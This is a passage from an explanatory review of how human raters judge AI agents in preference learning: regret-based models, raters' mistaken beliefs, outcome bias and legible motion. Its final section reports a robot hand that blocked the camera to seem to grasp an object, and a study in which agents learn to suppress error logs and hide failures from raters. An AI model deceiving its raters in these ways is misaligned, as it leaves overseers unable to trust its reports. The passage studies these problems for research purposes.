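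Knox and colleagues also fitted a formula with adjustable weights for the start, the rewards and the end, which reduced the error to 0.55. With the weight on the rewards inside the segment set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the end and −0.53 for the value of the start. Regret uses weights of 1 and −1 for these, and bootstrapped return uses 1 and 0. People apparently gave the end almost as much weight as the rewards, and gave the start a weight about halfway between those in the two formulas.

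Applied to the simple vans, the fitted formula predicts that a rater would prefer the van driving towards its destination 78% of the time, well above partial return's 50% but well below 98%. If one van wastes its moves near the destination while the other drives well from far away, it predicts that the rater would prefer the nearer van only 55% of the time, so participants like these would be close to undecided between good driving and a good position.

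Partial return misses more than where a segment leads. In the robot experiments of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's total reward above the video, as a guide for close calls. In some pairs, most of them chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. An indirect movement might add regret, but a clumsy one that loses no reward would not. Some of the gap between people's choices and partial return may therefore come from preferences that the programmed reward left out.

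### The agents trained on those choices

Better predictions matter to a developer only if they produce better agents. Knox and colleagues divided the human judgements into sets of different sizes, used each formula to fit a reward function to each set, and computed the best policy for that function. With about 180 judgements or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90, regret did so more often than partial return. The difference was similar when they used each formula to generate choices and then fitted the same formula to them. With 100 of these comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving on 90 of 100 random grids, and partial return did on 80.

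Partial return also needed specially chosen data to do this well. Knox and colleagues collected the human data in two stages, with about four-fifths coming from the first. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, regret scored 0.999 with the first-stage data, while partial return scored −12.7. In the second stage, they added pairs in which one van finished earlier than the other, specifically to improve partial return's results. When they removed just those pairs from the full data, partial return's score fell back to −12.7.

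The missing constant therefore caused the failure, because without it the software could not determine whether an extra move was good or bad. This is a serious problem for anyone who trains on clips from the middle of a task, but it is easy to avoid. With suitable pairs and a couple of hundred judgements, the wrong formula worked nearly as well as the better one in this small task.

Regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the value of states under the best policy for the reward function being fitted, and that policy changes with every adjustment to the rewards. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and used the best of them as an approximation. That was practical with six reward features on a grid, but they acknowledge that it may be difficult in complex tasks. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the problem by using the regret formula to train a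 policy directly, without fitting a reward function.

Regret has also changed how researchers simulate raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the 2022 study as its reason for not generating artificial judgements from partial return.

### Why the wrong formula often works

If people judge by something like regret, it is puzzling that software that assumes they judge by partial return has trained so many good agents. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. An action's optimal advantage is its regret with the sign reversed. It is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action.

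In the simple van task, each move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and each move away has an advantage of −2. Software that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the rater's choices. If the rater judges by regret, those numbers will be 0 and −2, and the software will use them as rewards even though the true reward is −1 for every move.

An agent trained on these numbers still learns to drive to the destination, because any move away from it lowers the total. It may even learn faster, because the van finds out after every move whether that move leads to an early arrival, whereas with the true reward it has to discover this over many runs. In simulations, agents did learn faster from the advantages than from the true reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the same argument to justify using the partial-return method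 on choices based on regret.

The argument holds only if the best action in every state scores exactly zero, and comparisons of equally long segments don't guarantee that. Adding 1.5 to both numbers gives +1.5 for a move towards the destination and −0.5 for a move away, which fits the rater's choices equally well. But a van that drives one cell away and back then earns 1 point per round trip, so it scores highest by going back and forth forever.

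Knox and colleagues tested for this problem in 1,080 training runs on small grids. They compared agents that used the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from two facts: whether the agent could gain points by looping, and whether the best policy was to finish the task. They recommend adding segments that continue past the end of a run, where the reward is zero. This brings the best scores closer to zero, but not all the way.

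They also use this idea to reinterpret how chatbots are trained. Developers fit a score to raters' choices between single responses, then train the model to produce the response with the highest score, as though the conversation stopped there. Ignoring later turns is odd if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the response's effect on later turns. This interpretation makes the usual method more coherent only if raters think about how the conversation will continue, which the study did not test because all its choices were simulated.

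Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a partial solution by how it is likely to turn out and by what the model could have written instead. They base this on psychological research into how people imagine futures and alternatives. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data, which is encouraging but only indirect evidence of how raters judge.

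### Raters who are wrong about the environment

Marklund and Van Roy object to regret because it treats raters' beliefs about the task as correct. In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. In clip A the robot takes one step left, away from the ordinary route, and in clip B it takes two. The rater mistakenly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. The rater therefore prefers clip A.

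Software that models approval in terms of regret, and uses the grid's true layout, which doesn't wrap around, can account for a rater's approval of a step into a dead end only by assigning a large reward to the cell at the left edge. The agent then goes to the left edge, which the rater never wanted for its own sake.

Under bootstrapped return, the rater may instead think the left edge is a promising place to be. The software can tell these two explanations apart if it has enough comparisons. A real reward at the edge would make raters favour every segment that passes through it, while a mistaken belief that the edge is promising would make them favour only segments that end there. Once the software has separated the rater's goals from their beliefs, it can pursue those goals using accurate information about the grid. Likewise, a rater who likes to see the opponent's queen captured may like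 it only because they expect it to lead to a win.

Marklund and Van Roy prove an Alignment Theorem that rests on two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the rater has a single set of beliefs about how the agent and environment will behave, and prefers whichever segment leads to the better future according to those beliefs. Under these assumptions, some combination of rewards and state values explains all the rater's choices, and the rewards in any such combination express the rater's true goals. The beliefs can be completely wrong as long as the rater uses the same ones every time.

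One easily overlooked condition is that the rater must assume the agent's starting point doesn't affect how much time it spends in each state in the long run. This condition fails if the rater thinks one mistake could leave the agent permanently stuck, while a better start would let it keep working. Raters may well think this about agents that can do irreversible damage.

To test the idea, the researchers simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 cells. One knew the walls were solid and the other believed the grid wrapped around. They made different choices between short segments, but the software recovered the same goal from both sets. It needed about 15,000 choices from each rater to bring the typical error in the rewards down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

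That is a lot of choices for such a small grid, and almost three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. The software must estimate a value as well as a reward for every cell, and a rater's strong beliefs about the future make the rewards harder to detect. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one rater's state values by 2, 4 and 8, learning became much slower. Learning became faster when both segments in every pair ended in the same cell, because the rater's guesses about what would follow then cancelled out. When raters can't be trusted to foresee what happens next, it therefore helps to show them pairs that end in the same place, where possible.

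The simulated raters made their choices using the bootstrapped formula, so the experiment shows that the method works on people who think that way. It would also work on raters who judge by partial return, since they behave like people who assign a value of zero to every ending. But if raters judge by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three formulas is guaranteed to recover their goals. Knox and colleagues' participants gave some weight to the start of a segment. Marklund and Van Roy say a term for the start would be easy to add, though it would presumably require even more answers.

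In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues tried a version of bootstrapped return on their human data, and regret did at least as well with every amount of data. However, they had taught participants the rules of the task and removed those who misunderstood them, so the problem bootstrapped return is meant to solve hardly arose. Developers should be more cautious about regret when raters know less than the agent, which is when they most need the agent's help.

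### Which future the rater imagines

A rater who understands the environment still has to decide which policy to assume the agent will follow after the clip ends. Under the regret model, the rater assumes the best possible policy. Assmus and colleagues object that raters may not know what that policy is, and instead assume that raters expect the agent to carry on as it has been doing.

This can change the scores considerably. Suppose a van needs two moves for every cell of progress because it keeps taking wrong turns. Its expected return is then −6 rather than −3 when it is three cells from its destination, and −14 rather than −7 when it is seven cells away. Adding −2 for the two moves in each segment gives bootstrapped returns of −8 and −16, so the gap between the good and bad segments doubles from 4 to 8. Raters who disagree about how well the van drives would therefore give preferences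 of different strengths for the same pair of segments. In riskier tasks they may even choose different segments, as Dandekar and colleagues show with their cliff road example.

Assmus and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for an agent that is still learning, because the rater only has to extend what they have just seen. But a second of video is a poor basis for predicting the next minute. A rater who sees the van turn the wrong way might conclude that it is lost, or that it is going round a roadblock.

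The software can make a similar mistake. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that regret-based methods treat all segments as though the best policy had produced them. So if one van does worse than another because it drives badly, the software may attribute the difference to luck in the environment. The paper suggests recording which policy produced each segment.

### When a bad decision turns out well

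In Knox and colleagues' human study, each move had a predictable result, so the better decision always led to the better position. When chance affects the result, a worse decision can lead to a better position. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $10 million. On average the buyer gets back $1, so buying it is a bad decision if money is all that matters. But a clip of the winning buyer shows a gain of $9,999,998.

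The full definition of regret ignores this stroke of luck. For each action it compares the total the agent could expect from the best action with the total it could expect from the action it took:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Buying the ticket has a regret of $1 whether it wins or loses.

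Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues contrast regret with the change in expected return, which is the rewards in the segment plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. When outcomes are predictable, this is regret with the sign reversed. When they aren't, agents also score higher for good luck. In one of their examples, a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it. A van that enters and happens to come out in a good place scores higher than one that avoids the gamble, even though avoiding it was the better decision.

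Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Kim and colleagues expect people to favour a decision that would have gone well in most of the likely scenarios, even if another decision happened to turn out better.

There is a good argument for rating the decision rather than the outcome. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and the agent can decline and get nothing. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Raters who go by outcomes and never make mistakes will rank winning first, declining second and losing third with either prize, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. Raters who judge the decision will prefer gambling when the prize is 11, even if the agent loses, and declining when the prize is 9.

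In theory, the software could work out the size of the prize from how often raters make mistakes. But under the standard formula, a rater would wrongly prefer declining to winning about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. No developer will collect enough answers to tell these rates apart. Knox and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated grids where a risky cell gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe cell gave 50. Software trained on regret-based choices reached near-optimal performance on all ten grids, while software trained on partial-return choices reached it on none.

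One counterargument is that rating a decision requires knowing the odds. A rater who sees one van come safely out of a tunnel does not know how many exits have sheep on them. It may be better to ask raters only how good each outcome is, and let the agent learn from experience how often each one happens. Marklund and Van Roy recommend the same division of labour for goals and beliefs. This works if the software can learn how much better one outcome is than another, but pairwise choices are a poor way to learn this when the differences are large.

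Whether raters should judge the outcome or the decision depends on whether they or the agent know the odds better. In a simulated game that the agent has played a million times, the agent's experience is probably the better guide, and raters should concentrate on outcomes. For rare disasters, raters know the odds better and should concentrate on the decision. If an agent deletes files without checking for a backup and nobody needs them, every clip will show a quick and successful clean-up. Only a rater who judges the decision, and knows how badly it can go, will mark it down.

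If a developer can restart the agent from the same point, raters could also see several continuations of each decision. Knox and colleagues mention related theoretical work by Joar Skalse and colleagues on choosing between whole distributions of outcomes. Ten continuations would be enough to reveal a gamble that fails half the time. They would probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs, so the developer would have to tell raters about that risk directly.

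## Telling raters what the agent is trying to do

To judge a decision apart from its result, a rater has to know what the decision was meant to achieve. Suppose a clip shows the delivery van turning off the main road into a side street. The turn is a mistake if the van is lost, an experiment if it is still learning and picked the turn at random, and the start of a sensible detour if there is a roadblock ahead. According to the third view, raters who can't tell these cases apart will credit and blame the agent for the wrong things, even if the clip is long and they know the streets well.

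"What the agent is trying to do" can mean the task its developer assigned, the goal it has actually learned, or the options it is weighing when it is unsure. A developer can always tell raters the assigned task, but can tell them the other two only if the system calculates them, as robots did in several experiments below. Most of this research was done between the mid-2000s and 2021, and much of it involved people teaching one robot rather than comparing clips from many runs. It is therefore better evidence about how people interpret an agent than about how well they would rate one for RLHF.

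### How people infer a goal from a movement

Raters who don't know an agent's goal will guess it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) draws on psychological research suggesting that people see behaviour as directed at goals and expect even robots to pursue those goals efficiently. In the standard model of this guessing, called inverse planning, an observer works backwards from the actions to the goal they would serve most efficiently.

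If we count only the cheapest route to each goal, the model needs one quantity, the detour $d_G$. This is what the agent has spent so far, plus the least it must still spend to reach goal $G$, minus the least it would have cost from the start. The probability of each goal is then proportional to

$$P(G)\,e^{-d_G}$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand.

Suppose the van starts at a crossroads with a bakery five cells to the east and a school five cells to the north, and each move costs 1. The van drives one cell east. This is on the shortest route to the bakery, so the detour is 0. The school is now six cells away, so going there would take seven moves in total instead of five, a detour of 2. The weights are 1 and 0.14, so an observer who first thought the two destinations equally likely would be 88% sure that the van is going to the bakery.

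| Cells driven east | Detour if going to the bakery | Detour if going to the school | Chance of bakery, starting from 50% | Chance of bakery, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 98% | 86% |

The guess strongly affects the rating. The van's two moves have a regret of 0 if the developer sent it to the bakery and 4 if the developer sent it to the school. A rater who has to guess will be almost certain it was the bakery, because the model assumes the van is competent, and the moves look the same whether the van is driving well to the bakery or badly to the school. If the destination was the school, more footage of the van driving east would only make the rater more confident in the wrong answer, while one line of text naming the destination would prevent the mistake.

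### Movements that make the goal clear

An agent can also reveal its goal by the way it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa call a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it. They call it predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. A motion is often both, but the two properties can conflict when several goals lie in roughly the same direction.

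For example, the bakery might be four cells east and three north of the van, and the school four cells east and three south. If the van drives east first, it stays on a shortest route to both for four moves, and the observer remains 50% sure of each. If it drives north first, the observer is 88% sure of the bakery after one move. Both routes take seven moves, so making the destination clear doesn't lengthen the trip. A robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects usually has to take a less direct path to make its goal clear. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, the hand bends away from the object it isn't reaching for.

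*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in studies with novice users that exaggerating a robot's movements helped people understand them, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the movements confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance on a task that people and a robot did together, and increased people's trust and comfort. The improvement in performance is more useful for rating, because people can trust a robot they have misunderstood. Dragan also extends the mathematics to deception. A robot that can calculate which movement best reveals its goal can also calculate which one best hides it. This is a reason for developers to design the legible behaviour themselves rather than let the agent discover which movements raters find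 convincing.

People may start rating before the agent acts. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020), a robot looked towards its choice before pointing at it, and participants began giving feedback while it was looking, before its arm had moved. When the robot hesitated and then chose wrongly, their feedback seemed to pause while its gaze shifted. Software that attributes feedback to the last completed movement would apply this early feedback to the wrong step.

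### The same step, praised and punished

Raters' judgements also depend on what they have seen the agent do before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. In the first two runs, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a safe but indirect route, and the good dog took the shortest safe route.

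In the third run, every dog took the safe but indirect route. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (treats). The first step received an average rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the bad dog's ratings differed significantly from the others. People gave opposite ratings to the same step because it was an improvement only for the bad dog.

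MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward expected if the agent acts as usual, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total expected if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of +4 for a dog that always takes the worst route and −5 for a dog that always takes the best one. Its regret is 5 whatever the dog usually does.

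Praising improvement is a reasonable way to teach, and MacGlashan and colleagues argue that software should use it. It does harm when the software is designed as if raters applied a fixed standard. TAMER, an earlier method, treats feedback as a fixed score for each action. As an agent improves, people tend to stop praising what it already does well, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which this could make a robot trained with TAMER unlearn a behaviour. Their method, COACH, instead uses the feedback directly to make actions more or less likely.

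Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can also learn suboptimal behaviour. They proved that a modified version works whether trainers judge an action by its reward, by whether it fits the desired policy, or by its advantage. The developer may not know which of these a trainer is using. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, report that the kind of feedback people give can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can change it.

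Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem. If two clips show the same agent starting from the same situation, the rater's expectations apply equally to both and cancel out. But if the rater can tell that one clip comes from early in training and the other from late, the expectations no longer cancel, and the rater may judge the early clip more leniently. Developers can reduce this bias by telling raters to judge both clips against the assigned task and by not revealing which version of the agent produced each clip.

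### Showing raters what the agent is unsure about

Showing people when an agent is uncertain could help them direct their feedback to where the agent needs it. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal tested this in the mid-2000s with the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, an online game in which more than 75 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. Players could reward the robot and guide it towards an object. In one version, the robot looked for a second at each object it was considering, so it looked around more when it was less sure.

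This gaze helped players match their guidance to the robot's needs. Players who saw it gave 48% of their guidance when the robot had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% for players who didn't see it. They gave 79% of it when the robot had three or fewer, compared with 85%. (Guidance given when there were exactly three options counts towards both figures.) However, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) note in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that the gaze made guidance less redundant but did not improve the robot's learning.

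Li and colleagues had 51 people train an agent to play Tetris by pressing keys to rate its moves as good or bad. Sixteen saw only the game. Nineteen also saw a bar chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move, and the other 16 saw the game with a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. Participants could train the agent as often as they liked for a week.

| Shown to trainers | Feedback, relative to the plain game | Lines cleared per game after training |
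|---|---|---|
| Game only | 1.0 | 927 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 3.9 | 645 |
| Agent's performance | 1.7 | 1,242 |

Both charts made people give significantly more feedback, but the group that gave the most, nearly four times as much, trained the worst agents on average. The differences in final performance were not statistically significant, so the uncertainty chart may not have made the agents worse, but there is no sign that the extra feedback helped.

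The chart's design may explain this. It measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from boards on which the agent had already received feedback, so any key press lowered the bar, whether the judgement was right or wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers focused on lowering the bar, and their simulations showed that feedback given for this purpose could reduce the agent's uncertainty without improving its play. They compare this to the management saying "you get what you measure". The chart also showed only how unsure the agent was, whereas the robot's gaze showed trainers which objects it was choosing between.

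### Questions that show what a robot has learned

In preference learning, the clips can give raters a wrong impression of what the agent knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height efficiently, it may show one clip in which it carries the dishes low and stacks them, and another in which it carries them high and doesn't stack them. A person who sees this pair will think the robot hasn't learned to stack dishes.

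Software that selects pairs for how much it can learn from them is therefore likely to make an agent look more confused than it is. Habibian and colleagues add a second term to the selection rule. For each possible question, the robot calculates

$$\text{information gained} + \lambda \times \text{person's belief in what the robot has really learned}$$

and asks the question with the highest total. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. To predict what a person will believe, the robot assumes that people interpret differences between the clips as signs of uncertainty and similarities as signs of knowledge. A pair that serves both purposes would show two different heights, with the robot stacking the dishes correctly in both clips.

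Habibian and colleagues first tested whether people draw these conclusions. Fifty people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only to reveal what it knew, then rated how well it understood each of three preferences. They correctly distinguished what the robot knew from what it didn't. In a follow-up survey, another 50 people did about equally well when each question covered one preference as when it covered all three.

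They then had ten people teach a real robot three tasks, to compare questions chosen for information alone with questions chosen for both purposes. The participants found the mixed questions easier and more revealing, but didn't rate the behaviour the robot learned as significantly better or worse. These are opinions about the process and the result, so they don't show that people judged the robot more accurately.

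A second study with ten new participants did test accuracy. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, then had it ask 12 questions. People who saw the information-only questions were unsure whether the robot had learned anything, even the preferences it had learned. With the mixed questions, they recognised that it had learned everything except the cup.

In another task, the same participants could stop teaching when they thought the robot was ready to use. It was typically ready after two to four questions. With information-only questions, they answered all 12 without deciding that it was ready. With mixed questions, they stopped after about six. This is probably the best evidence that showing people what an agent has learned makes their judgements of it fairer. But the sample was very small, the participants knew which features to look for, and they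 were judging the robot's overall readiness, not which of two clips was better.

Another way to convey a goal is to show raters the agent in other situations before they judge it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) did this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* with a simulated self-driving car that traded safety against speed. A clip of the car speeding up to merge in front of another car reveals much more about that trade-off than a clip of it on an empty road, where a cautious car and an aggressive one would both stay in lane at the speed limit.

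Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing such examples. One assumed that people reason perfectly and reject any goal for which the car's path wasn't exactly the best one. The others assumed that people can't distinguish a perfect path from a nearly perfect one. The researchers measured understanding directly by testing whether participants could anticipate what the car would do in new situations. One of the imperfect-reasoning models led to significantly better predictions than the perfect-reasoning model, and the rest did about equally well.

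The best results came from examples that also covered every kind of manoeuvre the car might make. Even an aggressive car sometimes has to brake and merge behind another, and people who have only seen it cut in will not expect that. Unlike the representative sample that Dandekar and colleagues recommend, examples chosen this way show rare manoeuvres more often than the car performs them. They explain the car's goal well, but raters also need to know how common each manoeuvre is, or they may misjudge how the car usually drives.

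Researchers are still working on how robots and people can correct each other's misunderstandings. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, uses targeted explanations to recover from misaligned rewards. But in 2022 Lindner and El-Assady listed as an open question which explanations would help people give better feedback, and none of the experiments above answers it for pairwise comparisons. To answer it, researchers could have two groups compare the same clips, tell only one group the agent's goal, and check both groups' answers against a known reward.

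### Whether good intentions should count

Raters who know the agent's goal may still not use it fairly. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments on what they called outcome bias. In one case, a doctor who knew the risk of death decided to operate on a heart patient. Participants were told the same risk, but they rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had lived. The outcome affected even the ratings of participants who said, when asked, that it shouldn't.

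Raters can sometimes use the outcome without being biased. Suppose a rater doesn't know whether an agent checked for a backup before deleting some files, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. Suppose also that deletions go wrong 1% of the time after a check and 20% of the time without one. If the deletion goes wrong, the rater should be 95% sure that the agent didn't check. The outcome is useful evidence here because the rater didn't see whether the agent checked. Once the rater knows that, the outcome gives no further reason to judge the decision well or badly.

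People may rely on outcomes even more when they judge machines. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described the same events to people, with either a person or a machine responsible, and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If this holds for raters, a note explaining what an agent was trying to do may have little effect unless raters are specifically asked about the agent's aim.

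Telling raters what the agent intends may make the training data worse, because a fitted reward function scores states and actions and usually doesn't account for motives. If the van scrapes a parked car on its way to the right address and raters excuse it, the software learns not to penalise scraping cars. Or suppose half the raters hear that the turn into the side street was an experiment and prefer it, while the other half hear that it was a mistake and prefer the alternative. The software then gets opposite verdicts on the same footage and scores the two options as equally good.

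This objection holds for excuses but not for the assigned task. A rater can't say whether driving east was good without knowing where the van was supposed to go. The software needs the destination too, or it will average the ratings of vans sent to different places. Raters should also judge the agent against the task, not against whatever goal it has learned, so a van sent to the school has failed if it drives perfectly to the bakery.

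Knowing the agent's learned goal can also help a rater predict what will happen after the clip ends, and it matters even more when people are deciding whether to deploy the agent. A van heading for the wrong address may end up at the right one because of a closed road, and a rater who sees only the arrival will expect it to succeed next time. Developers should be careful where they get this information, since a goal calculated from the agent's reward function and a goal the agent states in words are not equally reliable.

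Raters could therefore judge the decision and the result separately. To limit outcome bias, the software could first show the assigned task and what the agent knew when it acted, and ask whether the action was sensible. It would then show what happened and ask how good the result was. The developer could train on the rating of the result if the agent knows the odds better than the rater, and on the rating of the decision if it doesn't. If the van scrapes a car while following a sensible route, raters can still mark it down for the scrape without marking down its choice of route.

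## Showing raters what happened out of sight, and what came of it

A rater who knows the task and the agent's aim can still be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More footage from the same camera would not have helped the raters. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the video, which let raters estimate depth.

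According to the fourth view, this was an example of a general problem. Raters who see only part of what happened reward what looks good, so the gap between appearance and results grows as training goes on. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. If the hand accidentally blocks the camera and gets a better rating, training makes it block the camera more often.

Researchers call the rater's situation partial observability. It is common with language models because much of their work happens in the background. A user who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up after a web search usually hasn't seen the pages the chatbot read.

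### From what the rater sees to what the agent learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. Their model has four steps:

1. The agent goes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$. Its true return $G(\vec{s})$ is the total reward for the whole run.
2. The rater sees only the observations $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. Different runs can produce the same log.
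3. The rater forms a belief about what lies behind the log. $B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))$ is the probability the rater gives to each run $\vec{s}'$ that might have produced it.
4. The rater values the log at the average return of those possible runs, weighted by their probabilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the standard formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the true return. The software is designed as if the rater saw everything, so it wrongly treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return and trains the agent to maximise it.

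Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 and a failure −5. The log stays empty unless the installation fails, which leaves an error message. The agent can suppress the message, but a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't find out about it. The agent can also print a long report that proves a success, which reduces the value by 1 because nobody wants to read it.

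A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded and a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure. The log therefore looks worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-6) = 6.8$. An agent that has failed gets 6.8 for hiding it and −5 for admitting it. An agent that has succeeded gets 9 for proving it and 6.8 for staying quiet. The averages for the four possible policies are:

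| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Admit failures, stay quiet about successes | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Hide failures, stay quiet about successes | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Admit failures, prove successes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hide failures, prove successes | 1.5 | 7.9 |

The policy that looks best is actually the worst, and the best policy looks the worst.

Changing how suspicious the rater is doesn't solve this. The agent benefits from hiding failures unless the rater thinks a clean log has less than a 6% chance of meaning success, and from proving successes unless the rater puts that chance above 94%, so no single level of trust removes both incentives. But if the installer wrote "succeeded" or "failed" in the log and the agent couldn't remove it, the rater would rate every policy at its true value, and the first policy would rate highest.

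### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name the two kinds of bad behaviour in this example. To define them, they measure how far the rater's estimates are off in each direction. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the average amount by which runs look better than they are, counting runs that look worse as zero. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the average amount by which runs look worse than they are. They then compare the trained policy with the best possible one:

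- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained policy has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the rater. Hiding failures is an example.
- **Overjustification** means that the trained policy has a lower underestimation error but is actually worse. Paying to prove successes is an example.

Overjustification can do harm even though it gives the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

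Their main result, Theorem 4.5, concerns cases in which RLHF produces a policy that isn't the best, and the best policy isn't among those that look best. In every such case, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is quite simple. Write $J$ for a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average as it looks to the rater. The difference between them is the overestimation minus the underestimation:

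$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the left-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The right-hand side must be larger too, so either $E^+$ has gone up or $E^-$ has gone down, or both. The result is deceptive inflation if $E^+$ has gone up, because the policy also looks better, and overjustification if $E^-$ has gone down, because the policy is also worse.

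In the illustration, the best policy has an overestimation error of 0 and an underestimation error of 1.6. The policy that hides failures and proves successes has an overestimation error of 6.4 and an underestimation error of 0, so it has both faults.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the software has unlimited comparisons, and that the agent sees everything the rater misses. It also assumes that the rater compares runs by the standard formula, using fixed but possibly wrong beliefs about which events produced each log. Lang and colleagues consider the formula generous to raters, since real people make less orderly mistakes.

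The assumption of fixed beliefs matters more. If an agent always proves its successes, a clean log can only mean a hidden failure, and an attentive rater would eventually notice. Lang and colleagues show that the gap would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Such a rater could give accurate ratings on average without watching anything. Real raters will be somewhere between these extremes, and they may fall behind if the agent's behaviour changes quickly during training.

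The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. Many language-model agents write a summary of their own work, which gives them a more direct way to influence what the rater believes.

### What the simulated agents learned

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two installation tasks, with a program as the rater. In the first task, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The log records a successful CUDA installation, and it records a failed one unless the agent suppresses the error message. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either never tried to install it or hid a failure.

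The agent learned to suppress errors when CUDA had a 50% chance of installing and the rater thought there was a 50% chance that a silent log meant a hidden failure. If the penalty for a hidden failure was 1 higher than for a visible one, the agent would have stopped suppressing errors only if the rater had put that chance above 83%. When the researchers varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding failures, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

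A very suspicious rater caused a different problem. When CUDA had only a 10% chance of installing, the best policy was to install the driver and stop, for a return of 1. But the rater was 90% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure, and so estimated the return from stopping at −4.4. To show that it wasn't hiding a failure, the agent learned to attempt the CUDA installation and log the result, for an average return of −2.5.

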